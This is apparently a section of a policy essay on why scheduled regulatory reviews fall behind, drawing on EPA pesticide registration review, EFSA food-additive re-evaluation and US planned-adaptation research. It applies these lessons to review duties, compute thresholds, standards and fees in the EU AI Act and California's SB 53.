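If officials must review each of a list's N entries every T years, they have to finish N/T reviews a year. The regulator with 450 pesticide approvals and a 15-year cycle therefore needs to finish 30 a year. If it finishes only 20, 150 approvals will still be waiting after 15 years, when the first ones reviewed are due again. Its cycle would in practice last 450/20, or 22.5 years.

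A regulator that reviewed 40 AI models every six months would do 80 reviews a year. At 20 working days each, that is work for about seven people. If the number of models doubled every year, the regulator would need about 58 people after three years. With 40 models, it could cut the number of reviews from 80 to 50 a year by reviewing the ten most capable models every six months and the other 30 once a year.

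The formula gives every review equal weight, so a programme can look closer to finishing than it is if officials complete the easy reviews first.

### US pesticide registration review

US law requires EPA to check every 15 years that each registered pesticide still meets the standard for sale (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). EPA had until 1 October 2022 to review 726 cases registered before October 2007, each covering one ingredient or several related ones. Meeting the deadline required about 48 reviews a year, but EPA counted more than 550 interim or final decisions in 15 years, or roughly 37 a year.

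Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. More cases fell due before the new date, so the total grew. The later rows come from EPA's April 2023 update and its *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026).

| Date | Cases due | Interim or final decisions | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the 2022 deadline | 726 | More than 550 | Fewer than 176 |
| April 2023 | 789 | About 608 | About 181 |
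| End of September 2025 | 799 | 639 | 160 |

The number of decisions rose by only about 30 in the two and a half years to September 2025. At that pace, EPA would have needed about 13 years to finish the remaining 160 cases, but it had one year left. It described many of these cases as scientifically complex.

Most of the decisions were also interim, because EPA still had to check the effects on endangered species or hormones. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026) counts roughly 150 final decisions, mostly on antimicrobials and products with little use or low toxicity. The Center is a campaign group, but its count fits EPA's figure of 20 percent in April 2023.

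Some reviews are harder than others. On 28 September 2026, three days before the deadline, EPA issued its final decision on 4-CPA, a chemical that restricts root growth in sprouting mung beans. It found no risks. But on 22 September, EPA (2026) still described its review of glyphosate, one of the most widely used weedkillers in the world, as ongoing.

A pesticide can stay on the market even if its review is late. The National Law Review notes that EPA can cancel a registration only through a separate legal procedure. In April 2026, a House farm bill included a provision to extend the review deadlines again, to 2031. In a letter published by the Center for Biological Diversity, campaign groups objected that the industry would then seek another five years in every farm bill.

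Still, EPA imposed new restrictions on 70 percent of the conventional pesticides for which it issued a review decision, and cancelled some or all uses in 120 cases. Some of the restrictions may have been small label changes, but the figures suggest that many of the old approvals needed correcting.

EPA can also act on urgent new evidence without waiting for a scheduled review. In August 2024 it suspended the weedkiller DCPA because of the risk to unborn babies, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. The agency had demanded data from the manufacturer in 2013 but did not receive the crucial thyroid study until 2022.

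A review schedule can become a reason to put off responding to evidence. In its *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026), the Environmental Working Group asked a federal court to order EPA to act on a petition the group had filed seven years earlier. The group argues that EPA delayed because it had deferred the matter to registration review. This is one side's account, but it shows why a request based on new evidence needs its own deadline.

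### The EU's re-evaluation of old food additives

The EU asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to re-evaluate all 316 food additives permitted in the EU before 20 January 2009. Under the regulation (consolidated text, European Commission, 2021), EFSA had until the end of 2015 for colours, the end of 2018 for most other additives and the end of 2020 for sweeteners. Counting from 2010, EFSA had to complete about 29 re-evaluations a year.

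EFSA finished re-evaluating the colours in 2016, some months late. By November 2017 it had finished 53 percent of the whole list (EFSA, 2017). About ten years into the programme, EFSA had re-evaluated 207 additives, or about 21 a year, and had 109 left, including some that had been due in 2018. In March 2024, more than three years after the last deadline, EFSA was still holding sessions for industry on how it re-evaluates additives.

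EFSA had an advantage that EPA lacked, because the EU may remove an additive from its list if companies do not supply the requested data in time (European Commission slides, 2017). This gives the companies that sell the additive a reason to pay for studies, which nobody had for the waiting sunscreen ingredients. But it does not give EFSA more scientists to read the studies.

Regulators sometimes need to reopen a completed review, as they did with titanium dioxide, a white food colouring. In 2016 EFSA found no clear cause for concern but asked for more data. After looking at newer studies, it concluded in 2021 that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it in food the following year. If EFSA had followed a 15-year review cycle, it would not have looked again until 2031.

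A review schedule is much better than none, even if officials miss it by some years. Both programmes were late, but EPA had reached decisions on about three-quarters of its cases around the original deadline, and EFSA had finished about two-thirds of its additives after ten years. FDA, which had no such schedule, had not systematically re-examined GRAS substances since the 1980s.

### How rare planned adaptation was

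McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, asked how often US agencies update old rules in the light of new knowledge. They collected 32 federal initiatives to revise existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. Only five counted as "planned adaptation", meaning that they combined a prior commitment to reconsider a rule with an organised effort to gather new evidence, had been carried out in practice, and had changed the substance of rules.

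Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered it but left their rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff did not know of any that had been used to revise a rule.

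The five successful programmes covered air quality, aircraft safety, the safety of drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. McCray and colleagues found that the push for such programmes came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. Each programme separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. For instance, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the safety rules. Congress made the Board independent in 1975 after a dispute over faulty cargo doors, and the authorities have since adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

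The air quality programme shows that scheduled reviews can lead to revised limits. Congress required EPA to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it still tightened some limits, relaxed others and changed the one for particles three times.

EPA also changed what it measured. It first limited the total amount of particles in the air, including visible smoke. When studies linked illness most strongly to small particles, EPA set the limit for those under 10 micrometres across, and later for those under 2.5. A reviewer of an AI compute threshold may also need the freedom to change the measure, because compute could become a poor indicator of danger wherever the threshold is set.

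McCray and colleagues searched informally, so they may have missed some programmes. They also did not compare the reviewed rules with similar unreviewed rules, so the survey cannot show how much the reviews helped. The survey is better evidence that ordering agencies to review their rules is not enough. Every president from Carter to Clinton told agencies to re-examine existing rules, with little visible result.

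### Review duties in AI law

Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to carry out several reviews:

| Subject | Schedule |
|---|---|
| The list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices | Every year |
| Broader categories of high-risk use, transparency duties and the system of supervision | By August 2028, then every four years |
| The Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years |

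The annual reviews should be manageable because both lists are short. But the Commission only has to assess the lists and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. It can amend the list of high-risk uses itself by delegated act, while a new ban needs new legislation. If developers replace their models every six months, they will go through eight generations in four years.

The annual reviews do not cover the compute threshold. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary. An evidence trigger like this is weak when the body that would have to do the work also decides whether the trigger has been met, as the Commission does here. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

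California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which set the law's thresholds. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

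This arrangement has much in common with the successful programmes in the survey. The legislature requires the department to carry out the review and assess the evidence, but makes the decisions itself. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, which produces some new evidence.

But the department can only recommend changes. If it proposed a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, two generations of models later. The legislature could also ignore the proposal, and the law would not require it to explain why.

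### How a law inherits the delays of its standards

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, for example, but a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants needs to know how to measure accuracy and what result is good enough.

Suppose companies need a year to adapt their products to a standard. If the standard arrives in August 2025, they can comply by August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to begin. If it arrives in December 2026, they can't follow it in full until December 2027, whatever date is in the law. Legislators then have to postpone the law or let it be enforced against companies that do not yet know exactly how to comply.

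They chose to postpone it to December 2027 for sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the aim is to have the necessary standards and support in place before the duties begin. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The Commission had proposed a more direct link. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules for sensitive uses would have begun some time after the standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, and some would have had a reason to work slowly, because late standards would have delayed the rules.

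The final law removes that reason by fixing the start at 2 December 2027, the latest date in the Commission's proposal. The public therefore gets no earlier protection if the standards arrive sooner. A fixed date can also be postponed, as the earlier one of August 2026 was.

The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask "without undue delay" for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, according to the official text from the Future of Life Institute. This speeds up the request but does not make the committees finish. If a standard is late, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give companies the same presumption of compliance as a standard would, though the Commission would need the technical staff to write them.

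Updates can also be delayed after a standard is finished. The European standards bodies normally review each standard within five years, a period that spans ten generations of models. That may be often enough for EN 18286, which describes a company's internal procedures. But a standard that named a particular test for a model could become useless much sooner, and a company that followed it would still be presumed to have obeyed the law.

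### The case for leaving a rule alone

Frequent reviews also cause problems. Suppose a law requires developers to install a security system, and a careful company spends $30 million on it. If reviewers drop the requirement a year later, a rival that delayed has saved the money. After this has happened once or twice, every company has a reason to wait. Officials also find it harder to enforce a rule that everyone expects to change, and each review takes staff away from other work.

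Reviews may also give companies repeated chances to weaken a rule. A large developer can send lawyers to every consultation, while a small charity may manage only one. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may oppose regular reviews for this reason. They also suggest that many companies would prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing.

The Digital Omnibus gives this worry some support. Legislators reopened the AI Act partly because the standards were late, but they also narrowed the definition of a safety component and extended some small-company concessions to medium-sized companies. But they also added a ban on "nudification" systems and strengthened the AI Office. The US air quality reviews led to both stricter and looser limits, so reopening a rule does not always weaken it.

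A more basic problem with the argument from predictability is that a rule's effect can change with the technology even when its wording stays the same. A company could have read the AI Act in 2024, seen that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered only a few exceptional models, and found two years later that it covered an ordinary model of its own.

A schedule can provide much of the predictability that companies want. A law could allow a new threshold to take effect only on 1 January, after a year's notice, except in an emergency. It could also confine the review to the threshold, so that nobody could use it to remove the duty to test. Companies could still lobby for a higher threshold, but they would have less to gain.

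### Fees, automatic triggers and a duty to give reasons

A duty to review entries does little good if officials lack the money to carry it out. Until 1995 the US National Institutes of Health paid the core costs of revising the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients, and scientists reviewed most of them about every five years. After that funding ended, reviews took place only when enough sponsors agreed to pay for them. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed the support of nine government agencies.

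Fees can make the budget grow with the list, and Congress used them in the CARES Act reform of non-prescription drugs. EPA is supposed to collect an average of $42 million a year from companies with registered pesticides, mainly to re-examine older ones. But all its pesticide fees together provide only about a third of the programme's funding. Congress provides the rest, and in the 2025 fiscal year it gave $138 million, $28 million below the legal minimum. The law normally bars EPA from charging the fees when Congress provides less than that minimum, so that fees don't replace public money, but Congress waived the rule.

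A permanent duty to review needs permanent funding, and the power to charge fees can also expire. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress extended EPA's authority to charge fees for reviewing industrial chemicals only until 11 December 2026.

Frontier AI developers could afford the fees. If each review cost $250,000, 80 reviews a year would cost $20 million, or $500,000 a year for each of the 40 models, which is very little compared with the cost of training one. The regulator should collect the fees in a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that no reviewer's pay depends on pleasing a developer.

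Automatic triggers start a review even if officials would rather not. For example, a law could require a review of the compute threshold when more than 50 models exceed it, or of a capability test when the best model scores above 90 percent. But a trigger doesn't ensure that anyone finishes the review. The five-year date in the air quality law was automatic, and EPA still missed it. A trigger therefore needs a consequence for not finishing the review, such as a right to sue or a fallback number.

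Requiring an agency to give reasons is the least burdensome of these measures. Under a 1946 US law, anyone can ask a federal agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain a refusal. Critics can then respond to the explanation, and a court can review it. But an agency can avoid explaining itself by never replying, as EWG accuses EPA of doing. A law could prevent this by setting a deadline of perhaps six months and letting a court treat silence as a refusal.

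For a number such as the EU threshold, this duty would probably do more than fees. A few officials could examine the evidence within weeks, and every January the Commission would have to publish either a new number or its reasons for keeping the old one. Reviewing models takes much more work because somebody has to run the tests. A regulator that had to explain why it hadn't reviewed 40 models could truthfully say every year that it lacked the staff.
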